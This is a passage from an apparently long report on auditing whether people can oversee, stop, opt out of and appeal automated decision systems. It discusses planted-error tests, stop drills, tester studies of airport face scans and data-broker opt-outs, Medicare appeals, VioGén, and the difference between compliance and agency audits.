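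All of these tests involve some deception, since the reviewer takes an invented case for a real one. The auditor can limit this by telling staff and their representatives, in writing, that planted cases will appear over the next three months, without saying which or when. Pădurean and colleagues similarly warned their students that the AI was likely to make mistakes. The auditor should also promise in the notice that managers will not see individual results or use them for discipline. Some staff will read more carefully for a while after the notice, so a long test period is better than a short one. Testing staff without notice would give a more natural result, but it would conflict with the aim of checking whether the organisation respects their power to refuse, and they might never trust the auditor again.

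### Stop drills

Planted errors test whether people notice that one output is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat handover as a separate task, in which people take over because the AI has failed or reached the limit of its competence. Stop drills test handover, and they matter most where the system carries on unless someone intervenes.

The AI Act requires a way to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", which is not always the same as switching it off. If an AI agent stops after cancelling a traveller's hotel booking but before making the new one, the traveller has no room. In a benefits office, a safe state might mean that the system issues no new recommendations, existing payments continue and pending claims go to caseworkers. The auditor and the office should write down their definition of a safe state before the drill, rehearse on a copy of the system and agree when to call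 the drill off.

The auditor then asks the most junior person with the authority to stop the system to do so, on an ordinary shift, using whatever instructions she would normally have. An invented example shows what to time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The caseworker decides to stop the system and looks up the procedure |
| 10:12 | She finds that the manager named in it has left, and phones the deputy |
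| 10:30 | The deputy authorises the stop |
| 10:40 | The provider's help desk turns off the recommendations |
| 11:15 | Staff remove the last refusal letters from the printing queue |

The provider might report a response time of ten minutes, but the office took 75 minutes to reach a safe state. If the system makes 120 recommendations an hour, it made 80 more after the caseworker had decided to stop it.

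The auditor also checks how work continues while the system is off. Suppose the office decides 900 claims a day with the system and 300 without it. Each day without it adds 600 claims to the backlog, and managers will soon want it back on, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Caseworkers' skills may also have faded, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, so the drill should last long enough for them to decide some claims by hand and for experts to check the results. The system may also still affect decisions after it is switched off, for example if staff keep using yesterday's scores or another department's software acts on a stored copy.

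Finally, the auditor should find out what happens to people who stop the system. The last real stoppage is better evidence of this than the drill, where everyone knows the person had permission. The auditor should interview whoever ordered that stoppage and compare their appraisals, shifts and duties before and after it. A stoppage over a false alarm is especially useful to examine, because overseers can rarely be certain when they have to decide.

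A harder version of the drill tests whether anyone would stop the system without being asked. On a copy of the system, the auditor makes the software recommend refusing every claimant born in March, and counts how many cases go by before someone halts it. If people notice the pattern but only override the recommendation in their own cases, the auditor can ask each of them why they didn't stop the system. They may not have known that they could, or they may have seen someone punished for doing it.

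## Tests of opt-out and appeal by affected people

Planted errors and stop drills test staff, so they can't show whether a traveller can decline a face scan or a patient can get a refusal reversed. Interviewing staff can't show this either. Staff know which form to use and whom to phone, and they seldom hear from people who gave up halfway through a form or never learned that a system was involved. A clerk who has granted every opt-out request she received may therefore believe that opting out is easy.

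Officials at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) told auditors from GAO that travellers who opt out of facial recognition face no consequences. Privacy groups told the same auditors that officers and airline staff had warned people of extra security checks, longer waits and being refused boarding. The officials may have described the procedure correctly, but someone has to try opting out to find out what happens at the gate.

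### How to run the test

The auditor recruits volunteers or trained testers, who go through the process as ordinary members of the public would:

1. **Notice.** The tester records whether she learned that a system was involved, when, and from whom.
2. **Reasons.** She asks why she got the result, and checks whether the answer contains a fact she could dispute.
3. **Opt-out.** She asks for a person to handle her case instead.
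4. **Appeal.** She challenges the decision and waits for the outcome.

She should log each stage on the day it happens, noting the time, the number of steps, any cost, what information she had to hand over, who refused her and in what words, and the result.

People can get stuck at any of these stages. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, cite research on American state governments that gave people no notice of a decision, an inadequate explanation or too little information about how to appeal. They also cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a moderation decision. Users often got no instructions for appealing, and some complained that nobody had replied.

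Using two groups of testers helps. The auditor tells one group exactly which right to use and where to look, and tells the other only to do what they would normally do after a refusal. If the first group succeeds and the second fails, the procedure works but people don't know about it. If both fail, better publicity won't help.

### Face scans at American airports

US Customs and Border Protection compares travellers' faces with their passport or visa photos. US citizens can ask for a manual document check instead, and so can foreign nationals when an airline runs the camera at departure. Auditors from the US Government Accountability Office visited airports, a seaport and land crossings for *Facial Recognition* (2020) and looked at what a traveller would see.

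At one gate in Las Vegas, the cameras had been running for about two months without a privacy sign. Local officials had the signs in storage and put them up during the visit. Another sign at the airport said that CBP kept citizens' photos for up to 14 days, although the agency had more than a year earlier cut the limit to 12 hours. The signs told people to ask a CBP officer or gate agent for "alternative procedures" without explaining what these were, and CBP officers are not usually at the gates.

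The auditors also phoned CBP's information line five times over two months. Each time, either the line wasn't working or the operator didn't know where the agency was using facial recognition. Five calls sounds like very few, but if half of all calls got a correct answer, five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. (One long outage could account for several of them, so the true figure is less certain.)

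GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reports that CBP had since completed its notices but was still distributing new signs. GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented, citing a new website, extra training for call-centre staff, CBP's own survey of its signs and a written procedure for posting them. Most of this evidence comes from documents. In 2019, CBP's documents already called for signs at every location while the Las Vegas signs were in storage, so another round of visits and phone calls would be more convincing.

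The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security checkpoints, has its own facial recognition programme and presents it as voluntary. Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025), in *Comply to Fly?*, analysed 420 "scorecards" from people who travelled through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Of these travellers, 411 gave a clear answer about whether they had asked to opt out:

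| What happened | Travellers |
|---|---|
| Asked and succeeded | 195 |
| Asked and failed | 29 |
| Asked, but the result was unclear | 13 |
| Did not know they could ask | 83 |
| Were scanned before they could ask | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Did not ask, and gave no such reason | 8 |

An auditor who counted only the people who asked to opt out would report an 82% success rate, although 47% of everyone in the table opted out. TSA staff would have had little reason to notice the 83 people who didn't know they had a choice.

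These percentages don't describe travellers in general. Buolamwini and colleagues work with the Algorithmic Justice League, which wants TSA to halt the programme and circulated the survey to its own audience while telling people of their right to refuse. Ordinary travellers are probably less aware of that right. They may also be treated better than the sample suggests, since people with a bad experience have more reason to fill in a scorecard. Official complaints are a poor alternative because TSA's complaints process has no category for facial recognition. TSA received only 97 complaints that mentioned it between May 2023 and February 2024.

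### California's right to stop the sale of personal data

Since 2020, Californians have had the right to tell a company to stop selling their personal information. Data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, must put an opt-out link on their home page. In May and June 2020, volunteers for Consumer Reports (2020), an American consumer organisation, tried to use this right.

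Software assigned each volunteer a broker at random from the state's register. The volunteer looked for the link, followed the instructions and completed a survey straight away, with follow-ups after one week and 21 days. The last survey came at about the legal deadline of 15 business days, so it could pick up brokers that had never replied. The final analysis covers 642 requests by 403 people, three for each of 214 brokers. (The report's summary gives a higher figure of 543 participants.)

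On 42.5% of the sites, at least one of the three volunteers couldn't find the link, and on 12.6%, none of them could. The failures were concentrated on particular sites, which suggests that the websites were more at fault than the volunteers. If every site were equally hard and each volunteer had the same chance of missing the link, that chance would have to be about 17% to produce the first figure. All three would then miss the link on only 0.5% of sites, or about one site in the whole study, but they missed it on about 27. Consumer Reports checked those sites and found at least 24 companies with no link on their home page. Another company had a link, but a cookie banner covered it until the visitor clicked "Allow".

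After finding the opt-out link, volunteers often had more steps to complete. Some brokers asked for a photo of a government ID or a selfie, and some asked for an advertising ID that people had to download an app to find. One asked volunteers which company had contacted them, which they had no way of knowing. At least 14% of the time, a burdensome or broken process stopped people from opting out, and about 46% of the time they were left waiting or unsure whether it had worked. Yet volunteers were satisfied with the process about 47% of the time, so an easy opt-out is possible.

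The volunteers came from Consumer Reports' membership, partner organisations and social media. They were unpaid, read English and probably knew more about privacy than most Californians. If they couldn't find a link after being told what to look for, other people are unlikely to find it, but someone with less time or experience might still struggle with a site that the volunteers found easy. Some volunteers may have made the wrong kind of request, or missed a confirmation in their junk mail.

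Researchers have since tested more companies and other kinds of request. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) manually requested access to personal data from all 543 brokers then on the register. Consumer Reports and Wesleyan University tested whether 40 online retailers honoured a browser signal that tells every website a person visits not to sell or share their data. Many appeared to ignore it. Both organisations support the signal's use and helped create it, but other researchers can repeat the test.

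### Requests made together

A person who asks for her own data learns about one case, but people who ask the same organisation can pool their answers and compare them. Suppose 60 claimants each ask a benefits office why it refused them. Every letter looks reasonable by itself, but 45 of them contain the same paragraph, which suggests that the office isn't giving individual reasons. The claimants can also see whether the office answered some people in ten days and others in sixty. Drivers like those who took Ola to court could use pooled records to see whether people with similar journeys got different scores or pay. The people who join may not be typical, so the auditor needs to check any pattern against a random sample if one is available.

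People can also appoint an agent to make requests for them. Consumer Reports (2021) acted as the authorised agent for 124 Californians and asked 21 companies to stop selling their data. It reported that its researchers sent each company requests from ten people by hand, which was laborious. An agent spares people from repeating the process hundreds of times, but an auditor should test requests made by agents and by individuals separately, because a company may answer one kind and ignore the other.

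### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Testers can follow a few dozen appeals to the end, while official statistics cover far more but are easy to misread. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people, often require a patient's doctor to get approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their representatives appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals fully or partly succeeded.

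Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 were appealed and 93 of those were overturned, while the other 885 went unchallenged. An auditor might conclude that the right of appeal exists but is hard to use, since few people appealed, though most who did won. On this reading, many of the 885 unchallenged denials would also have been overturned on appeal.

People may have appealed only when they had a strong case, and the 2024 figures don't rule this out. Insurers wrongly denied about 380,000 requests if all the unchallenged denials were correct, or about 3.3 million if those denials would have been overturned as often as the ones people appealed.

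KFF's other figures count somewhat against the second explanation. If people with the strongest cases appeal first, the success rate should fall as more people appeal. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, but more than 80% of appeals succeeded throughout. Differences between insurers don't fit the explanation well either. Kaiser's members appealed the lowest share of denials, 1.6%, and also had the lowest success rate, 51%. But Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals. The mix of denied treatments may also have changed over the years, and KFF has no breakdown by type of treatment.

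A third possible cause of a high success rate is that the appeal included a document missing from the first request. The insurer's original decision may then have been reasonable given the information it had, though the patient still had to wait.

An experiment would separate these explanations better. Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 patients with new denials and offers a randomly chosen half of them help with an appeal:

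| | No help | Help offered |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Appealed | 58 | 200 |
| Won | 47 | 140 |
| Success rate | 81% | 70% |

In this invented example, the success rate falls, so people without help had been choosing stronger cases. But the help produced 142 extra appeals and 93 extra wins, a success rate of 65%, so many people with good cases had not been appealing. If it had produced only five extra wins, the selection of stronger cases would be the better explanation. The auditor should also record why appeals succeeded and how long they took. In KFF's figures, a victory like Frances Walter's would count as a success even if it came after her savings had gone. The figures also don't show whether any insurer changed the rule behind a denial. Process tracing is needed to establish that.

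### The women scored by VioGén

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police in most of the country complete a questionnaire with 35 risk indicators. A system called VioGén uses the answers to assign one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", and that level determines how much police protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a finding that police left the system's score unchanged in 95% of cases.

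Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, first contacted the Interior Ministry in 2018. It got a meeting only after asking a member of parliament for help, and the ministry never accepted its offer of a free, confidential audit. So Eticas audited the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 survivors. An interviewer with experience of gender violence cases spoke by phone to 31 women who had gone through VioGén between 2019 and 2021.

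Of these women, 35% had not been told their risk score. One thought the score was used to calculate the distance for a restraining order. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, which police often gave them soon after an attack, usually without a lawyer or psychologist present. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. An override log would record whether an officer changed her score, but not that her answers might be unreliable.

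The interviews also covered events before any log began, including two obstacles that a test starting with the questionnaire would have missed. One woman said police refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers accepted the complaint and VioGén rated her at high risk. Another waited at a police station from 4 p.m. until 4 a.m. to report to a different officer.

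Thirty-one interviews can establish that these things happened, but not how common they are. The women came from one network, and even in a random sample of that size, a result of 35% would be compatible with a true figure from about 21% to 53%. Eticas says its findings can't be generalised, but the lack of information does seem to extend beyond its sample. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries New York Times reporting, found that victims rarely knew about the algorithm's role in their cases, and that the government had refused to open it to an outside audit.

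The lack of access weakened the statistical half of the audit more. Without VioGén's records, Eticas used public data on 126 women whose partners or former partners killed them after they had gone to the police. It counted a woman's risk as underrated if she had no protection order. By this measure, the system had recognised the danger to 48 of 100 women with children and 6 of 21 without, and Eticas concluded that women without children systematically got lower scores. That conclusion is too strong, because judges decide on protection orders, so an order is not the same as a score, as Eticas acknowledges elsewhere. With so few women, a gap this large would also arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The ministry could settle the question by releasing the scores.

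### Measuring a penalty for refusal

People are penalised for opting out if they get slower or worse service, or face more suspicion, than similar people who don't opt out. Testimony alone can't show this. In Buolamwini and colleagues' survey, 27 travellers described extra manual screening after they opted out, but some might have been given it anyway.

The auditor therefore needs a comparison. Pairs of testers with the same kind of documents join the same queue, and a coin toss decides which of them opts out. Tossing a coin matters because people who choose to refuse may differ from those who don't, for instance by travelling at quieter times. Forty pairs might produce these invented results:

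| | Opted out | Accepted the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the desk | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Sent for an extra search | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Officer criticised or questioned their choice | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Some of the five-minute difference may be unavoidable, since reading a passport takes longer than taking a photo. Travellers whom the camera fails to match also get a manual check, so the auditor can time those checks for comparison. If they take two minutes, the other four minutes are a penalty for refusing. The extra searches and remarks need no such adjustment, because an officer can check a passport without them.

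Whether four minutes is too much depends on the limit in the audit's criterion. Some travellers may also have waited much longer than the average. One traveller in the survey said that waiting for extra screening had contributed to a missed flight. Elsewhere the penalty may take months to appear. A claimant who asks for a human caseworker may wait eight weeks instead of two, or find a note on her file the next time she applies. The auditor therefore has to follow both the claimants who ask for a caseworker and those who don't until they get a final decision, and then check their files.

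People may also go along with a system because they fear a penalty for refusing that doesn't exist. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* reports that a TSA agent wrongly told Jeff Merkley, a US senator, that opting out would cause delays. CBP argued that its signs didn't need to say more about opting out because there were no consequences. GAO was right to disagree, because a traveller who has heard such a warning can't know that it is false. The auditor should report feared and actual penalties separately, because a clear sign can correct a false belief but won't shorten a real delay.

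### Risks to testers and to other people

Testers can suffer the penalties they are measuring. At least one data broker in the California study used details from a volunteer's opt-out request to put them on a marketing list. The risks are much greater for someone who lives on a benefit or has an uncertain immigration status. An auditor shouldn't ask such a person to put a real payment at risk. The auditor should also have a lawyer available, agree when to stop and cover any losses. Eticas avoided distressing questions, let women skip any question or withdraw, and removed names and places from the transcripts.

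A false report of domestic violence would take officers away from women in danger, so nobody should test VioGén with invented cases. A false benefit claim may be a crime and takes up staff time that real claimants need. If the organisation cooperates, a senior official can authorise a small number of invented claims without telling front-line staff, and the auditor can withdraw each one before it delays anyone else. Without that cooperation, it is safer for the auditor to accompany people through appeals they were already going to make. Consumer Reports did not need invented people because its volunteers were exercising their own rights.

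The people most likely to fail at opting out or appealing are the least likely to volunteer for a test. An online survey misses those without internet access, and an unpaid test in English excludes people who can't spare the time or don't speak the language. Networks of survivors can't reach women who never told anyone about the violence, and Eticas cites a national survey in which only 21.7% of women who had suffered such violence had reported it. Auditors can recruit through food banks, advice centres and disability groups, pay testers for their time, and provide interpreters. If the organisation will supply a list of everyone it refused, the auditor can draw names from it at random. The list omits anyone who gave up before getting a decision, so the auditor should also look for unfinished applications.

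## How agency audits differ from compliance audits

A compliance audit checks whether an organisation meets stated requirements, such as a law, a standard or its own policy. Most audits don't check whether claimants can complete an appeal, so an office can pass one even if no claimant ever has. Compliance auditors often read the same documents and interview the same people as agency auditors, but they may reach the opposite verdict.

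### The steps of a compliance audit

Suppose a benefits office has two written rules. A caseworker must review every refusal that the system recommends before the letter goes out, and every caseworker must take a yearly course on the system's limits. An auditor would check these rules in six steps:

1. Set the criteria. The auditor decides what counts as meeting each rule. A refusal might count as reviewed if the record contains a caseworker's sign-off dated before the letter.
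2. Agree the scope. This might be all refusals at the main office from January to June. Decisions to cut an existing benefit would then fall outside the audit, even if the same system recommends them.
3. Draw a sample. The auditor picks refusals at random from the full list. If 59 out of 59 have a sign-off, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the refusals lack one.
4. Make inquiries. The auditor asks managers and caseworkers how the review works, and who does it when someone is ill.
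5. Inspect the records. The auditor compares these answers with the sign-offs, the software permissions and the attendance list for the course.
6. Give an opinion. The auditor reports whether the office met each rule and lists the exceptions. If the office withheld records, the auditor may have to decline to give an opinion.

The office could get a perfect score even if its caseworkers approve each refusal in five seconds. The auditor would have applied the criterion correctly, because under it a sign-off counts as a review. A stricter criterion, such as a log entry showing that the caseworker opened the payslips, would have caught some of these approvals. The audit's result therefore depends heavily on the first step, choosing the criterion.

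An organisation can also take on requirements by adopting a voluntary standard. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers who is responsible for AI, how the organisation assesses risks, and how it reviews and improves its procedures. The organisation decides which of the standard's controls apply to it and has to justify leaving any out. To certify the organisation, an outside auditor checks the paperwork and then how the organisation follows it, and returns every year for a shorter check. A certified company has shown that it has a system for managing AI, but a buyer would still need other evidence that its overseers catch mistakes.

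### The two kinds of audit compared

| | Compliance audit | Agency audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the organisation meet the stated requirements? | Can named groups of people understand, refuse and revise the system in practice? |
| Criterion | A law, standard or policy that someone else has usually written | Limits on delay, effort and risk, which the auditor sets before looking at the evidence |
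| Evidence | Mainly documents, sampled records and interviews; sometimes a repeat of the check itself | The same, plus observation, decision logs, process tracing, planted errors and tests by affected people |
| Auditor's skills | Knowledge of the requirements, sampling and record-keeping | Also interviewing, experiments, statistics and knowledge of the work |
| Cost | Usually lower, since the auditor works from existing records | Usually higher, since staff and testers have to take part |
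| Repeatability | Two auditors with the same criteria and records should agree | Results vary with the staff, cases and workload, and people learn from the test |
| Consequence | Possibly a fine, a lost certificate or an order to fix the breach | Usually a recommendation, unless a law or contract gives the finding force |

Only the first two rows follow from the definitions. The others describe common practice, which has exceptions. A compliance auditor can run experiments if a law requires effective oversight, and an agency auditor with no budget may have to rely on documents and a few interviews.

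Because the criteria differ, an office can pass either audit and fail the other. If caseworkers study every file but often forget to sign off, they would fail the compliance audit of the review rule even though they do review the files. Caseworkers who sign off every file unread would pass it. But if they do so because of a quota or pressure from a manager, an agency auditor would find that they have no effective power to refuse the system's output.

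### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer and colleagues compare the two ways of testing compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules: checklists and empirical tests of real overseers.

A checklist turns each legal requirement into an item to tick. Two sample items from Langer and colleagues are that the overseer has been made aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust AI too much, and that the overseer has had adequate training. An assessor can tick both after looking at a certificate. Checklists are cheap and familiar, but they can pass oversight that doesn't work, because a caseworker who has learned about automation bias can still accept a wrong score. Adding items doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Langer and colleagues point out, the list has no natural end. It could go on to cover the skills an overseer needs or the number of hours someone can watch a screen.

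Empirical tests, such as planting errors for overseers to find, can show whether oversight works, but they cost more and their results may not transfer to another workplace. Researchers can also use them to compare designs, for example by giving two groups of overseers different explanations of the same outputs, though a reliable answer may take several studies.

The paper argues a position and reports no experiment, but other studies support both sides of its argument. Under a checklist, the Polish job advisers would have counted as having authority to override, because they had it on paper. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues tested were far better at fixing hidden mistakes in one task than in another, so a result may not transfer even between two jobs done by the same people.

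Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. If a checklist doesn't give a sufficiently clear result, the assessor could add an empirical test. This would save money, but it relies on bad oversight producing unclear answers. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose 100 offices complete a checklist, and oversight is ineffective in 30 of them:

| Checklist result | Oversight works | Oversight doesn't work | Total |
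|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pass | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Unclear | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Clear fail | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If assessors test the 14 unclear offices and every test is accurate, they find six with ineffective oversight. Together with the four that clearly failed, that makes 10 of the 30 offices where oversight is ineffective. The other 20 still pass, so nobody has a reason to check them again.

Testing the unclear offices is still a good use of money, since 43% of them have ineffective oversight, compared with 25% of the offices that clearly passed. But the assessors also need to test some of the clear passes at random. If they tested ten, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one with ineffective oversight, and would then know not to trust the checklist. They should also test offices where a missed error would do the most harm, whatever the checklist result.

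It is also hard to know what either method should measure. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available. Small businesses without a compliance department, meanwhile, may avoid a useful system because they can't tell whether using it would break the law. An empirical test with no agreed pass mark solves neither problem, because someone still has to decide whether, for example, catching 60% of planted errors is enough.

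### How financial auditors test a review

Compliance audits can be thorough. Financial auditors have spent decades working out how to tell whether a manager's review of the accounts is effective, and their rules are stricter than many proposed for AI.

American listed companies use internal controls, which are procedures for preventing or catching errors in their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors who check these controls. Its standard for that work, *AS 2201*, separates a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch important errors when people with the right authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if the people who carry it out follow the procedure and have that authority and competence.

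The distinction also applies to a benefits office. Suppose the office's procedure tells caseworkers to check each score against a one-page summary, and the summary leaves out disabilities. The design is faulty, because caseworkers who follow the procedure perfectly will still miss errors about disability. If the procedure instead requires them to read the full file but they don't have time, the operation is faulty. The office would fix the first problem by changing the summary and the second by changing the workload.

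Auditors start with the errors that could seriously distort the accounts, then choose to test the controls that should stop those errors. They don't have to test every control. They often do a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the company's books using the same documents and software as staff. The riskier the control, the more evidence they need. Concluding that a control works also takes more evidence than concluding that it doesn't.

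The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily provide, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again. It says "Inquiry alone does not provide sufficient evidence" that a control is effective. An assessor who relied only on a manager's assurance that caseworkers can override the system would not meet this standard.

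Whether documents rank above observation should depend on who made them and whether that person had to complete them to get on with their work. In the Copenhagen operating room, the records greatly overstated what staff did, and only the recordings revealed it, so an agency auditor might object to putting documents first. But that ranking ordinarily holds, and financial auditors can often use documents unlike a ticked box, such as a bank statement from outside the company. Observers also see a control only while people know they are being watched.

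Financial auditors know the weakness of the ticked box too. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective. The alert gives an example of what to do instead. A company has four branches. Each month, the controller at each branch compares its expenses with last year's figures and with the forecast, looks into any difference above a set threshold, and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. To test this review, the auditor would:

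- consider whether last year's figures and the forecast are a sensible basis for spotting errors;
- check whether the threshold is low enough;
- assess whether the controllers and the chief financial officer are competent to do the review, and whether they do it often enough;
- repeat the comparison for selected months, and see whether the controller picked out the same differences and dealt with them properly;
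- observe some of the meetings or read summaries of them, and find out what the company corrected as a result.

The threshold matters because small errors can add up. If a total error of $100,000 would be serious and controllers investigate only differences above $90,000, they would miss two $60,000 errors in separate accounts.

An agency auditor could test a team leader's weekly check of caseworkers' decisions in much the same way. The auditor would take ten past weekly reports, mark the decisions that look wrong, and compare them with the ones the team leader questioned. If the auditor marks 30 decisions and the team leader questioned only two of them, the signatures on the ten reports are poor evidence that the team leader really checked the decisions.

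Re-performance is less informative when errors are rare. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of cases and the auditor repeats 25 randomly chosen reviews. There is a 78% chance that none of the 25 cases contains an error, so the auditor would see how caseworkers handle correct outputs but learn little about whether they catch wrong ones. Auditors can test this by planting errors. According to the alert, auditors of accounts likewise can't infer that a control works just because they found no errors in the figures. The company's staff may have made none that year.

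The alert gives the views of the PCAOB's staff, and the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page states that such documents are not rules. Auditors have also found it difficult to test management reviews. The PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) lists insufficient testing of these reviews among the most pervasive deficiencies in audits of internal control.

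A financial audit is meant to establish whether investors can rely on the accounts, so even a perfect one would not show whether people can understand, refuse and revise the systems they live under. A benefits office's reviewers could catch nearly every overpayment while claimants wait a year for an appeal. An agency auditor can borrow the methods of financial auditing, but still has to choose criteria that cover those claimants.

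### New York City's law on hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses such an algorithm in hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the algorithm.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies with it by publishing the figure, though the employer may be breaking other laws.

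For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The study explains why nobody can tell how many of the 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets this definition. Two employers could buy the same software, and only the one that says it gives the score the most weight would need an audit. An employer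 with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

The high ratios are hard to interpret for the same reason. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have kept those results private. Employers have a strong incentive to do so. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published audit showing a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

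Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected the 44 public audit reports they could find by early November 2024. They note that even some auditors have argued that these audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, then examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 posted audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

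The department relied on complaints to find violations, so the Comptroller's staff also tested whether complaints could reach it. They phoned the city's 311 information line with questions about hiring tools, and the line misrouted 75% of their calls. An agency auditor would run this kind of test on behalf of affected people. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints at the time of publication, but that may not mean candidates were content. Many who tried to complain by phone may never have got through, and candidates had no easy way to know whether the law covered the tool they faced.

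The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It has also become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained staff and funding. More staff could find more of the faults in posted audits, but they would have a harder time dealing with employers that have decided the law doesn't apply to them.

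An agency auditor would instead object that the law gives candidates little power to refuse the algorithm. The notice must tell candidates how to request a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. The researchers point out that a candidate can always decline to apply. For someone who needs a job, that is a severe penalty for refusing an algorithm. An employer that posts a flawless audit and sends every notice on time can therefore turn down every request for a human assessor and still comply with Local Law 144.

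### Audits as rituals

Local Law 144 is a recent example of a problem that Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that many had become "rituals of verification", which reassured the public without establishing much about the work they examined.

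Auditors can rarely judge the work directly. They can't sit through every lesson or operation, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling quality. Organisations respond by producing whatever makes that system easy to audit. Power described two results. Some organisations keep the audit separate from their real work, with a specialist team that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, the audit changes the work itself, and staff spend their time on what the auditors will count.

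In a benefits office, a compliance team might write an excellent override policy that no caseworker reads. Caseworkers might also add a paragraph of reasons to every file because the auditor samples those paragraphs, so they have less time to read the evidence.

Inspecting the auditors' work raises the same problem again, because the inspectors' judgments also need checking. The PCAOB inspects the work of audit firms and reports the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the improvement between the 2024 and 2025 inspections as remarkable. The reported share would fall whether the firms had improved or the inspectors had become more lenient.

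Agency audits could become rituals too. If an office plants the same 40 errors every spring, caseworkers will learn to recognise them, and the hit rate will rise without any change in how they handle real cases. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should vary the timing, type and amount of their testing from year to year so that companies can't predict it. An agency auditor can do the same by planting new errors, tracing different complaints and sending testers to a different office.

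Defenders of compliance audits can reply that fixed criteria make duties enforceable. If a law requires an office to answer appeals within 14 days and the office takes 60, a claimant can point to the breach and a regulator can impose a fine. If an auditor finds only that appeals are "hard to use in practice", the office can disagree and do nothing. Fixed criteria are also fairer to the organisation, because it can find out beforehand what it has to do.

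New York's experience mostly supports this reply. The duty to post an audit is precise, and anyone can check a website for one. The law is vague about who has to post an audit, and that is where enforcement is hardest. But one review of 32 audits found one problem and another review of the same audits found 17, which shows that precise duties also need a competent inspector.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear, because an agency audit can also use fixed criteria. An office could commit in writing to answer 95% of appeals within 14 days, or to have at least 30 of 40 planted errors lead to an override that takes effect. Power's objection would still have some force, because staff can work towards any target, but catching an unfamiliar error is harder to fake than a signature.

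The consequences also affect how honestly people take part, which is why airlines promise pilots that observations won't lead to discipline. An employer that could be fined heavily for a failed test might pressure the staff who take it, or choose only its best caseworkers to take it. It may be better to penalise organisations for neglecting duties, such as running the tests and fixing the problems they reveal, than for poor first results.

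### Current law and standards

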